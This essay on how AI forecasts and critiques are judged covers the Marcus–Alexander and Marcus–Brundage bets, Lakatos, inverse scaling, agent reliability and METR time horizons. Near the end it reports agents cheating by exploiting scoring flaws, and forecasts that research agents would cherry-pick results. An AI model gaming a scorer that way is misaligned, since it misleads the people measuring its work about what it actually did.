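After the bet, Alexander asked GPT-4o for a harder picture. The fox had to wear lipstick, hold a red basketball under its arm and read a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. Alexander admits in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the result wasn't quite right. Readers noticed that the shoulder under the raven didn't properly belong to the fox. GPT-4o also tended to draw clocks and watches at ten past ten, whatever time the prompt specified.

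Image models had improved, so it now took a more complex prompt to make them fail. GPT-4o could manage the few relations in the bet's scenes, but not the longer list in the new prompt. A person could reread the instructions and check off each item. Alexander suggests that GPT-4o was like someone who had heard the prompt once and had to draw it from memory. He admits that he can't prove this, and that the comparison is awkward because the model has access to the prompt throughout.

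Other failures have returned after a repair or an improvement. KataGo's ring weakness came back after retraining, and GPT-5.2 always failed the car wash question that GPT-5 had usually got right.

Making things up has been the longest-lasting failure. Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 an unreliable interpreter of the world in 2020. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, still puts making things up first among the things that smart people can usually avoid and machines can't. He gives no error rate for either year, so the problem could have become much less common. His statement shows that it was still common enough in September 2026 for a critic to cite it without expecting to be contradicted.

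### Marcus's reply

Marcus argued that Alexander had retested the wrong thing. He readily admitted that newer models had fixed some of his examples, but said the list was meant to illustrate general weaknesses in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, in keeping track of people and objects, and in staying on the subject. He thought nobody could seriously claim that any model of 2022 had solved even one of these. For Marcus, the right test was whether the same kind of error could be reproduced, and he thought it plainly could.

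Davis's best evidence was how little effort he needed to produce a failure. That spring, users had discovered that GPT-3 did better on some reasoning tests if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis signed up for GPT-3 and got a wrong answer with this method on his first try. He wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was that burying the cow would take a few hours and a new cow would take nine months to be born, so Sally should expect the cow back in nine months.

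Others had independently found similar errors. Researchers at the company AI21 had published examples of language models giving more weight to old facts than to newer ones, and several people had reported the same difficulties with DALL-E 2 as Marcus and Davis. This counters the suspicion that the errors only reflected the two critics' skill at devising strange questions.

Marcus also said that the goalposts had not moved since *Rebooting AI*, the book he and Davis published in 2019, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. In it they called for systems with a dependable understanding of the world, and the prompts were only samples of what such a system would get right. On this account, a critic who replaces a failure that has since been fixed with a new one is drawing another sample from the same population, much as a teacher sets different questions each year to stop students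 memorising the answers.

This is a good defence of the practice, and Alexander accepted part of it. He drew a comparison with ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A critic might complain that it greets a user who says "hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation. Fixing that wouldn't make ELIZA intelligent, and the critic could fairly go on saying it wasn't. But Alexander objected that we couldn't learn from Marcus's examples whether language models had the same kind of limit, because the next model kept getting them right.

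The teacher comparison also raises a problem for Marcus's defence. A teacher who sets equally difficult questions every year can see whether the class is improving. If the critics' questions have to get longer or stranger to cause the same number of errors, the models are getting better at what the questions test. Marcus allowed for this when he wrote that GPT-4 might take three paragraphs to break instead of one. He saw it as the same lack of understanding, made harder to see. But a weakness that takes three times as much text to expose is a smaller weakness for most users, whatever causes it.

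### Should a lasting failure support a lasting benchmark?

Readers of the GPT-4 retest also objected that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to turn it into a benchmark on which models keep doing badly. A critic who can only supply new examples may be describing whatever the latest model happens to get wrong.

Marcus has a partial answer. He said in 2025 that well-known examples are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train on them. Models might therefore come to do well on a published benchmark while still having the weakness it was meant to test. But this doesn't excuse critics from building one, because they could keep the questions private, or publish the procedure for writing them and produce a new set for each model.

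Researchers have tried several times to build a benchmark that stays hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3, which kept most of its games secret, seemed to show a lasting weakness in March 2026 but no longer did by September. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a newer benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, made of assignments from working professionals. Agents complete about a quarter of them. Its designers wanted to test the widespread prediction that agents will surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The benchmark is too new to show whether it will stay hard, and agents' first score on it is far higher than their first score on ARC-AGI-3.

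KataGo is a better example for the sceptics, because its ring weakness is precisely defined and persisted through several attempts to fix it. Nobody has yet shown a class of failure in everyday reasoning that is as well defined and as hard to fix.

### When changing the standard is fair

"Moving the goalposts" suggests cheating, but people change standards for different reasons, and some of them are good.

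It is cheating if a person names a test, accepts that passing it would refute their claim, and then keeps the claim after a model passes. This is unfair because the person had already agreed what the result would mean. Vitor would have cheated in this way if he had refused to pay on the grounds that the prompts were too easy. The same is true of a person who says that no model can draw the llama, sees a correct drawing, and then insists that they had meant a llama with a surprised rider.

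Dropping a test because it turned out to measure the wrong thing can be reasonable. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter's prediction was wrong, and the sensible conclusion was that chess is a poor *proxy* (an easier-to-test stand-in) for general intelligence. Continuing to treat chess as decisive would have meant calling Deep Blue generally intelligent.

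Someone who drops a proxy should still admit that they were wrong to think the task required some deeper ability, since a machine has done it without that ability. After this has happened with chess, simple arithmetic in words, and pictures of foxes in lipstick, they should be less confident about the next task they choose. Alexander's description of the cycle is fair criticism of anyone who is just as sure each time.

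Adding tests is different again when the concept has no complete definition. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind, and nobody has a full list of what that includes. A critic can't notice that a model is unable to learn from yesterday's mistakes until the model is good enough at other things for this to be the obstacle. A reader of the GPT-4 retest argued that "it's not AGI yet" remains a reasonable answer as long as each newly noticed ability is clearly an important part of human intelligence. The reader said people ask whether a system is AGI to find out whether it has such flexibility, not to give its makers credit.

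The argument has a limit, because human abilities can be subdivided forever. If critics can always require another ability, no system could ever qualify as AGI, and we would learn nothing about how capable a system is from hearing that it's "not AGI yet". The argument also applies only to the claim about AGI. A sceptic who adds a new requirement for general intelligence every year has given no reason to doubt that average scores are rising, and the growing list of requirements that models have already met is some evidence that they are.

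### Lakatos on revised theories

These cases have something in common with an old problem in the philosophy of science. Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, noticed that scientists rarely abandon a good theory because of one bad result. They keep its central claims, which he called the *hard core*, and change some supporting assumption instead. Lakatos thought this was often the right thing to do. In a 1970 essay he proposed judging the change by what it adds:

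- A revision is *progressive* if the new version predicts something that people wouldn't otherwise have expected, and at least some of these predictions come true.
- It is *degenerating* if it only explains away results that are already known.

Astronomers made both kinds in the nineteenth century. Uranus wasn't following the path Newton's theory predicted, so they assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This saved the theory and also let them calculate where to point a telescope. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted place. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they assumed another unknown planet, Vulcan. This was a real prediction too, but nobody ever found Vulcan. Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

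Marcus's central claim is that language models have no dependable model of the world. When a newer model correctly answers one of his examples, he says this is because it has seen more text, or perhaps that very example. This explanation could protect his claim however many examples newer models get right, but it also predicts that new questions of the same kind will still cause failures. He offered to bet on this prediction for GPT-4.

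Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected Marcus and Davis to find plenty of failures. That prediction was weak by Lakatos's standard, because both theories implied it and its success couldn't favour either. A prediction about how quickly the failure rate would fall, or where it would stop falling, could have distinguished between them.

Marcus made a more distinctive claim in 2022, when he said that large language models would stay weak at understanding the world unless developers combined them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as ordinary computer programs do. Many of today's models can write and run programs, so he can reasonably say that part of their progress went the way he recommended. By 2025 he was saying that his main claim in 2022 had been that "pure scaling of training data" wouldn't solve reasoning or hallucinations, the false statements that models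 invent.

This version of the claim is compatible with almost any result. Under it, a success by a model with tools shows that symbolic methods help, and a failure by the same model shows that language models are unsound. To make the claim progressive, Marcus would need to say which tasks models will remain unable to do without tools, and then see whether they do them anyway. GPT-4's correct answers to the 15 prompts count against his side because they didn't depend on running a program.

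Alexander's theory needs the same scrutiny. He holds that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding, and that models are moving from shallow patterns to ones as deep as people use. No single picture could contradict this theory, because a correct one would show that the patterns are now deep enough and a wrong one would show that they aren't deep enough yet. His explanation of the fox with the newspaper is better, because it implies that a generator able to draw one part at a time and check each part against the prompt would get the whole scene right, though he didn't say when this would happen.

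He had made a more specific forecast in 2022, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. He suggested that one possible test was whether the model could beat a ten-year-old at such questions. The car wash results of early 2026 are relevant to this forecast, which has more than three years left.

### Optimists who change the standard

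Optimists can also lower a standard until something meets it. Alexander did this in September 2022, when he counted an orange ball as red and recounted only because an outside judge made him.

Redefining AGI has larger consequences. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, considers AGI already achieved. His example was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular before fading. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. A definition that such a system can meet leaves out most of what people wanted the term to mean.

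In the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. He expects to reach it within a couple of years, in a form that will still be jagged. This could become an excuse, since any later failure might count as jaggedness. But Brockman also said that, at a minimum, the system will be able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. That claim is testable, and enough failures on ordinary office work would show he was wrong.

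Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that claims like Huang's depend on weakening the term "AGI". They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to the paper, this emphasis on generality stayed broadly stable for years until others replaced it with benchmark scores or economic value.

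They are right that a high benchmark score doesn't meet the older description, but their history is a little oversimplified. OpenAI's charter has defined AGI by economically valuable work since 2018, long before any system came close to meeting that definition, so it can't have been a response to recent results. The 2007 definition also describes a scale of intelligence without setting the point at which AGI begins, so somebody still has to choose one.

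Forecasters can move the date as well as the definition. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades many such forecasts, marks this one "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says Musk just quietly moved the date back.

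Musk also changed the content of the prediction. He now leaves out physical work, which makes the prediction easier to meet, but he requires superhuman performance at every digital task, which is harder than being smarter than one person. The waiting time has changed little, from about 20 months in 2024 to 16 months now. The new forecast isn't progressive by Lakatos's standard, because Musk's short post doesn't explain why the old one failed or what we should see before the new date if he is right this time.

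The revision of *AI 2027* came with a fuller explanation. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the *AI 2027* team published measures for tracking its scenario, and in February 2026 estimated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the expected pace. The team then moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. The new range is roughly consistent with that estimate. Early 2025 to the end of 2027 is a little under three years, and at two-thirds of the pace the same progress would take a little over four, ending in 2029.

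This was a missed forecast, and the new dates shouldn't hide that. But the team had said in advance what to measure, published an unfavourable grade, and used that grade to revise the dates. Later measurements can also contradict the new forecast. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, so his dates need watching for the same reason as Musk's.

A forecast can also seem to come true because people forget its terms. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, AI was writing far less than 90% of code across the industry. In January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Anyone who counts this as fulfilling the forecast has extended its deadline and narrowed it from the whole industry's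 code to one company's.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A dated bet makes all these changes harder, because both sides have to write down the test, the deadline and the judge before they know the result. The most ambitious one in this argument is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, published its terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

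| Human level | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The best people in the world | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

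Brundage and Marcus took the tasks from lists Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, but left out those that need a robot, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which makes it hard for Marcus to raise the standard later. Only six tasks are below the highest level, so Brundage needs at least two successes at the highest level to reach eight.

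If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. In an ordinary bet, these odds would suit Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, that would require a chance of about 89% on each one, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity. Brundage used the odds to show how confident he was, and both men asked readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from them.

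The terms also address some familiar excuses. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, although developers may adapt one system to each task within reason. Brundage doesn't need a company to have done every task, since companies may see no profit in some of them, such as writing obituaries. The judges will instead ask whether the tasks were feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

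Even so, the terms needed adjusting after the bet was public. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out problems with the proof task. Marcus and Brundage then limited it to proofs that use results already in computer-checked libraries, or that the system can connect to them by reading up to N extra pages. They set a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20 but left N to be decided. They also specified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times*. The changes were fair because both men agreed to them years before the deadline. The mutually agreed panel of judges will still have to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber", and a dispute over whether a ball was red suggests this will be hard.

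In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's intermediate prediction that no single system would do more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 he wrote that the number AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero".

That count is one contestant's opinion, and it looks low in at least one respect. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games, though small grid puzzles are very different from almost any video game. If the judges gave Brundage the video game task, he would still need seven more. They haven't ruled on any of the ten tasks, and the deadline is 31 December 2027.

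## Failures that would count against a forecast

Marcus and Brundage agreed three years ahead what would decide their bet. Most forecasters never say which failures would show that they were wrong, so other people have to work it out from the forecast. A failure is strong evidence against a forecast when:

- the forecast gave it a low probability before the test
- a rival view gave it a much higher probability
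- the tester chose tasks in a way that could just as easily have turned up a success
- it persists in later models from several companies, or blocks something that the forecast needs.

If a forecast gives a failure a 5% chance and a rival view gives it 80%, the failure favours the rival by 16 to 1. If the two probabilities are 70% and 90%, the failure favours the rival by only 1.3 to 1.

By these standards, Claude Opus 4.5's ten wrong answers to the car wash question are weak evidence against a forecast. Sceptics had long predicted errors of that general kind, but forecasts that average performance would rise also allowed for them. The question became famous because chatbots failed it, and the next Opus model answered it correctly every time.

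### A panel of 200 tasks

Suppose someone forecasts that the best model's error rate on everyday tasks will fall from 40% to 10% in a year. A tester draws 200 tasks at random from a large pool, and this year's best model gets 80 of them wrong. Next year the tester draws another 200 and tests that year's best model on them.

The forecast implies about 20 errors. If each task has an independent 10% chance of failure, the standard deviation is

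√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2

and the count should fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. Finding 24 errors therefore fits the forecast, even though a critic could publish 24 embarrassing screenshots. Finding 72 doesn't fit, since that is close to the 80 errors we would expect if nothing had improved.

The margin should be wider if the forecast covers models from several companies, because their true error rates will differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points around 10%, the standard deviation of the error count rises from about four to about nine.

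| Errors found | Standard deviations above 20, if every model has the same error rate | Standard deviations above 20, if models differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 72 | 12.3 | 5.8 |

Thirty-five errors would clearly count against the forecast if every model had the same error rate, but would be only mildly surprising if error rates differ between models. Seventy-two errors would clearly count against it in either case. A forecaster who wants to be held to the result should state the margin beforehand, because otherwise they could excuse a bad result by saying that models vary a lot.

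The panel also has to distinguish the forecast from rival forecasts. Suppose a sceptic expects errors to fall only to 20%. If both forecasts are treated as fixed error rates, 24 errors would favour the 10% forecast by about 60 to 1. But 29 errors would be about equally likely under both, and more tasks would be needed to decide between them.

The total number of errors can match the forecast even when the model has a serious weakness. For example, a model might fail exactly 20 tasks, as forecast, and those might be the only 20 on the panel that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. The forecast about the average would be correct, but the failures would count against a forecast that AI will take over office jobs if those jobs need that skill and later models still lack it.

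### When larger models did worse

Some failures have grown as models got bigger, which is a more serious problem for forecasters than failures that merely persist. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence that contained a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. In another, the model had to use familiar symbols with new meanings, such as π set to 462.

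McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes: larger models sometimes repeated memorised text instead of following the instructions, imitated bad reasoning from their training data, did an easier task that resembled the real one, or picked up a misleading pattern from the examples in the prompt.

The contestants were searching for failures, which would normally make the results weak evidence, but the organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants couldn't test. Most of the winning tasks showed the same trend in a majority of the model families. People who checked a sample of the answers agreed with at least 98% of them on every task, so wrong answer keys didn't cause the trend.

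A critic who extended those curves to bigger models would still have been wrong about most of the tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM on all 11. Its largest version was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest model, and on one it improved throughout. The researchers suggest that small models guess, medium-sized ones do an easier task instead of the intended one, and large ones can ignore the easier task, but they didn't test this explanation.

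Despite the recovery, PaLM's largest model was still no better than its smallest, or was close to guessing, on several of the tasks. However, adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend from the remaining four tasks.

The effect has reappeared in models that answer questions about pictures. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller models from the same family on particular types of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

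Many of these cases could be luck. Only 133 of them are significant at the usual 5% level, and if size made no difference, chance could produce up to about 520 such results in that many comparisons. But the largest gaps are hard to explain by luck. On 150 jigsaw questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) was right on 44 that the 32-billion version got wrong, and the reverse happened on only 11. If the two were equally good, a gap that large in the smaller model's favour would occur about once in 230,000 comparisons. Thirteen types of question also showed a reversal in at least three of the four families.

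Saxena and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the reversals might be smaller in normal use. They also compared models of different sizes within a family, whereas a forecast is about later models, which also differ in training.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a bigger effect, with small models beating large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points on 115 problems. But the average includes only problems on which small models did better, so it is weak evidence about how the models compare in general.

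Another way to look for persistence is to compare the kinds of mistakes that small and large models make. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted open models' errors on mathematics problems into types and ranked the types by frequency. The ranking for three small Qwen models combined was nearly the same as for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a correlation of 0.91 (identical rankings would score 1). For Llama models the correlation was 0.88, and between the two families it was below 0.5.

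The number of errors changed much more than the ranking. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 57.9% and the 72-billion-parameter model failed 36.8%. A critic could therefore find the same kinds of mistakes in every model in a family even though the error rate fell by more than a third.

Some errors are also easier to work around than others. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and *variance*, inconsistency between attempts. For a question that a model gets right with probability *p*, the split is

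(1 − p) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

with bias squared first on the right and variance second. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten, so its error of 0.3 was 0.09 bias and 0.21 variance. At that rate, taking the majority answer from 11 independent tries would be right about 92% of the time. All of Opus 4.5's error was bias, so a majority vote would also have chosen walking. Its mistake looked more like a lasting obstacle than GPT-5's, yet Anthropic's next Opus model didn't make it.

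### Small errors in long jobs

Even a rare error can keep a forecast from coming true if a job gives the model many chances to make it. An example is a job with 100 steps, where each step succeeds or fails independently and one uncorrected error ruins the result.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
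| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model that gets 99% of single steps right will fail most of these jobs. But the same arithmetic also supports optimistic forecasts, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a graph of single-step accuracy, yet it makes the achievable job ten times as long. Recovering from mistakes also helps, since an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs half of those errors does as well as one that gets 99.5% of steps right.

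The steps in a real task aren't independent, so researchers have to measure reliability directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made some tools fail.

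One of their measures is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes three times out of five scores 0.04. Two agents can both succeed in 80% of runs and get very different results. If one always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other passes every task four times out of five, its consistency is 0.36. A company could learn which jobs to keep away from the consistent agent, but the other agent might fail at any of them.

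Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and very small ones on the assistant tasks. Newer models gave better estimates of how often they were right, but on the assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These results are much better evidence against some forecasts than a viral mistake is, because the researchers counted successes as well as failures, and the weakness lasted for two years in models from three companies. The weakness counts against a forecast that businesses will soon leave agents to work alone. It matters less for a forecast about assistants whose work a person checks, and Rabanser and colleagues note that programming assistants became popular despite being unreliable.

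The study used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each. Its consistency measure also can't stay low as accuracy approaches 100%. When average accuracy is *a*, the lowest possible consistency is (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

Marcus raised a related objection in May 2026, when he criticised METR's use of a 50% success rate. Few employers would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. Epoch AI had already shown how much the choice of success rate matters. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%, and extending the same curve to 99% gave less than a minute.

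METR responds to this kind of criticism that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the 99% horizon to follow the same trend. If so, requiring 99% reliability changes the date at which AI reaches a given level more than it changes the rate of progress. On Epoch AI's curve, the 99% horizon is about one-hundredth of the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.6 doublings. The stricter standard would delay any given horizon by about two years if horizons double every four months, and by about three and a half years if they double every 196 days, METR's long-run rate. But METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon, so its expectation is an extrapolation.

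The professionals who attempted METR's tasks often failed the long ones too. But Epoch AI warns against using this to excuse the models' failures, since some of them lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the way METR paid the professionals encouraged them to give up early.

Even the 80% figure is disputed. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the success rate on a random task more than easy ones raise it. For what appears to be Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about five minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already reflects the hard tasks, because it includes every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated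 errors in the estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty.

### Benchmarks and real work

A model can be reliable on a benchmark and still be unable to do the job that the benchmark seems to represent. Epoch AI uses email as an example. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and language models have been able to write reasonable ones for years. But answering an email also requires information and preferences that a model doesn't have. A reply about a job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free, and a reply about a project may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

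The choice of tasks to measure also matters. If METR had existed in the early 1990s and measured time horizons in chess, it might have concluded that computers could already do tasks lasting hours or days. That conclusion would have been a terrible guide to when computers could answer email.

METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work. It also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. An automatic test can check that a program gives the right output, but a colleague might still reject the program because nobody else could maintain it.

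A gap like this doesn't necessarily contradict a forecast. If real work always needs a horizon ten times as long as the benchmark suggests, and horizons keep doubling every four months, the delay is about 13 months. A gap that widens every year would be more damaging, because rising benchmark scores would then be a steadily worse guide to when AI could do the work.

AI research is the work that matters most for forecasts of an "intelligence explosion". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do it. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. On a six-point conference scale, researchers who had worked on the original papers gave one attempt a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

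The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Their early ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and never started again. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, later failed at one of the questions in much the same way, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

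This failure blocks something that many forecasts need, but it wasn't very surprising. Before the tests, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents' work would earn at least a weak acceptance. Suppose that a sceptic would have said 10%, and treat the two papers as independent. Two rejections then favour the sceptic by

0.9² / 0.7² = 1.7 to 1

Failures by both papers would favour the sceptic by 9 to 1 over someone who had given each paper a 70% chance of success. The real ratio is smaller because both papers came from the same model, so their results are not independent.

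The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions their own way. Several of the researchers who designed the tests acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI research will become self-accelerating. Four of them also worked on the reliability study, so the two projects aren't independent. Two papers are a small sample, and it isn't clear how much AI companies depend on this kind of research. Agents are already good at improving a system when a computer can score each attempt, and that may be enough to speed up progress considerably.

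Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models do no better, the failure will be much stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon automate research.

### Recognising a break in the trend

A new model that scores below the trend line isn't necessarily a sign that progress has slowed, because individual models always scatter around the line. A *prediction interval* is the range in which a new result should fall, usually 95% of the time, if the old trend continues. For a straight line it is

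ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here *ŷ* is the predicted value, *s* is the typical distance of models from the line, *n* is the number of models, *x* is the new model's release date and *x̄* is the average date. The multiplier *t* depends on *n* and is about two. The 1 under the root represents a single new model's scatter around the line. The other terms represent uncertainty about the line itself, which grows for dates further ahead.

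Suppose 13 models came out two months apart, their time horizons doubled every four months, and the models typically fell half a doubling above or below the trend line. The doubling time then suddenly lengthens to 12 months.

| Months after the slowdown | Prediction interval | Shortfall of a typical new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | ± 1.3 doublings | 0.3 doublings |
| 6 | ± 1.4 doublings | 1.0 doubling |
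| 9 | ± 1.4 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
| 12 | ± 1.5 doublings | 2.0 doublings |

Progress is now three times slower, but a typical new model stays inside the interval for nearly nine months. A run of models below the line would reveal the slowdown sooner. METR's graph would have been even less sensitive for much of 2026, because METR couldn't reliably measure the best models' time horizons until it added longer tasks.

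The intervals also assume that the trend has the right shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of growth to METR's results. One is steady exponential growth, two allow the growth to speed up, and the fourth eventually levels off. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Type of growth | One-month horizon (average estimate) | 125-year horizon (average estimate) |
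| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year figure matters because it is one proposed threshold for an AI that could automate programming. The 95% ranges for when AI will reach it are wide, from June 2031 to October 2033 under steady growth and from July 2028 to March 2032 under quadratic growth.

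A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out the models from before 2024, and expected the alternatives to fit the longer record badly. Moss, who did the reanalysis, added the older results and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. People who use the fitted curve to forecast 2030 are relying mostly on their prior beliefs about its shape.

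Cheating creates another problem. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR has people check suspicious runs and rescore them if necessary. Suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks of eight hours each, passes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, the choice of scoring changes the estimated horizon fourfold:

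| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 40% | 5 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 11 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 21 hours |

METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it treated cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. Cheating is a failure to someone who wants the work done, but leaving the run out may be more accurate when measuring what the model is able to do, because the run doesn't show whether the model could have finished honestly. Forecasters need to decide how to count such runs before seeing the result, since either choice could make a trend appear to break or continue.

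### Grading forecasts

The survey of the 12 collaborators shows how specific predictions can reveal errors in both directions. Some questions had only 11 answers.

| Prediction about the research agents | Support beforehand | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They will take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 | They did |
| They will get stuck on errors they can't fix | 9 of 11 | They fixed all but one |
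| They will manipulate or cherry-pick results | 7 of 11 | The team found no evidence of it |
| The paper will have obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Both papers broke the page limit |
| They will produce some findings that interest the experts | Median chance of 60% | They did |

The collaborators were right to expect poor research but too pessimistic about the engineering. A single judgment of whether the agents "failed" would have hidden this difference.

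The *AI 2027* team graded its own forecast and found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the expected pace, a result that is harder to interpret. On a single graph, this gap could easily be noise. If a forecast predicted three doublings in a year and models achieved two, the one-doubling shortfall would be well inside the prediction interval in the example above. The grade is more informative because the team tracked several measures, although measures that depend on the same models tend to miss their forecasts together.

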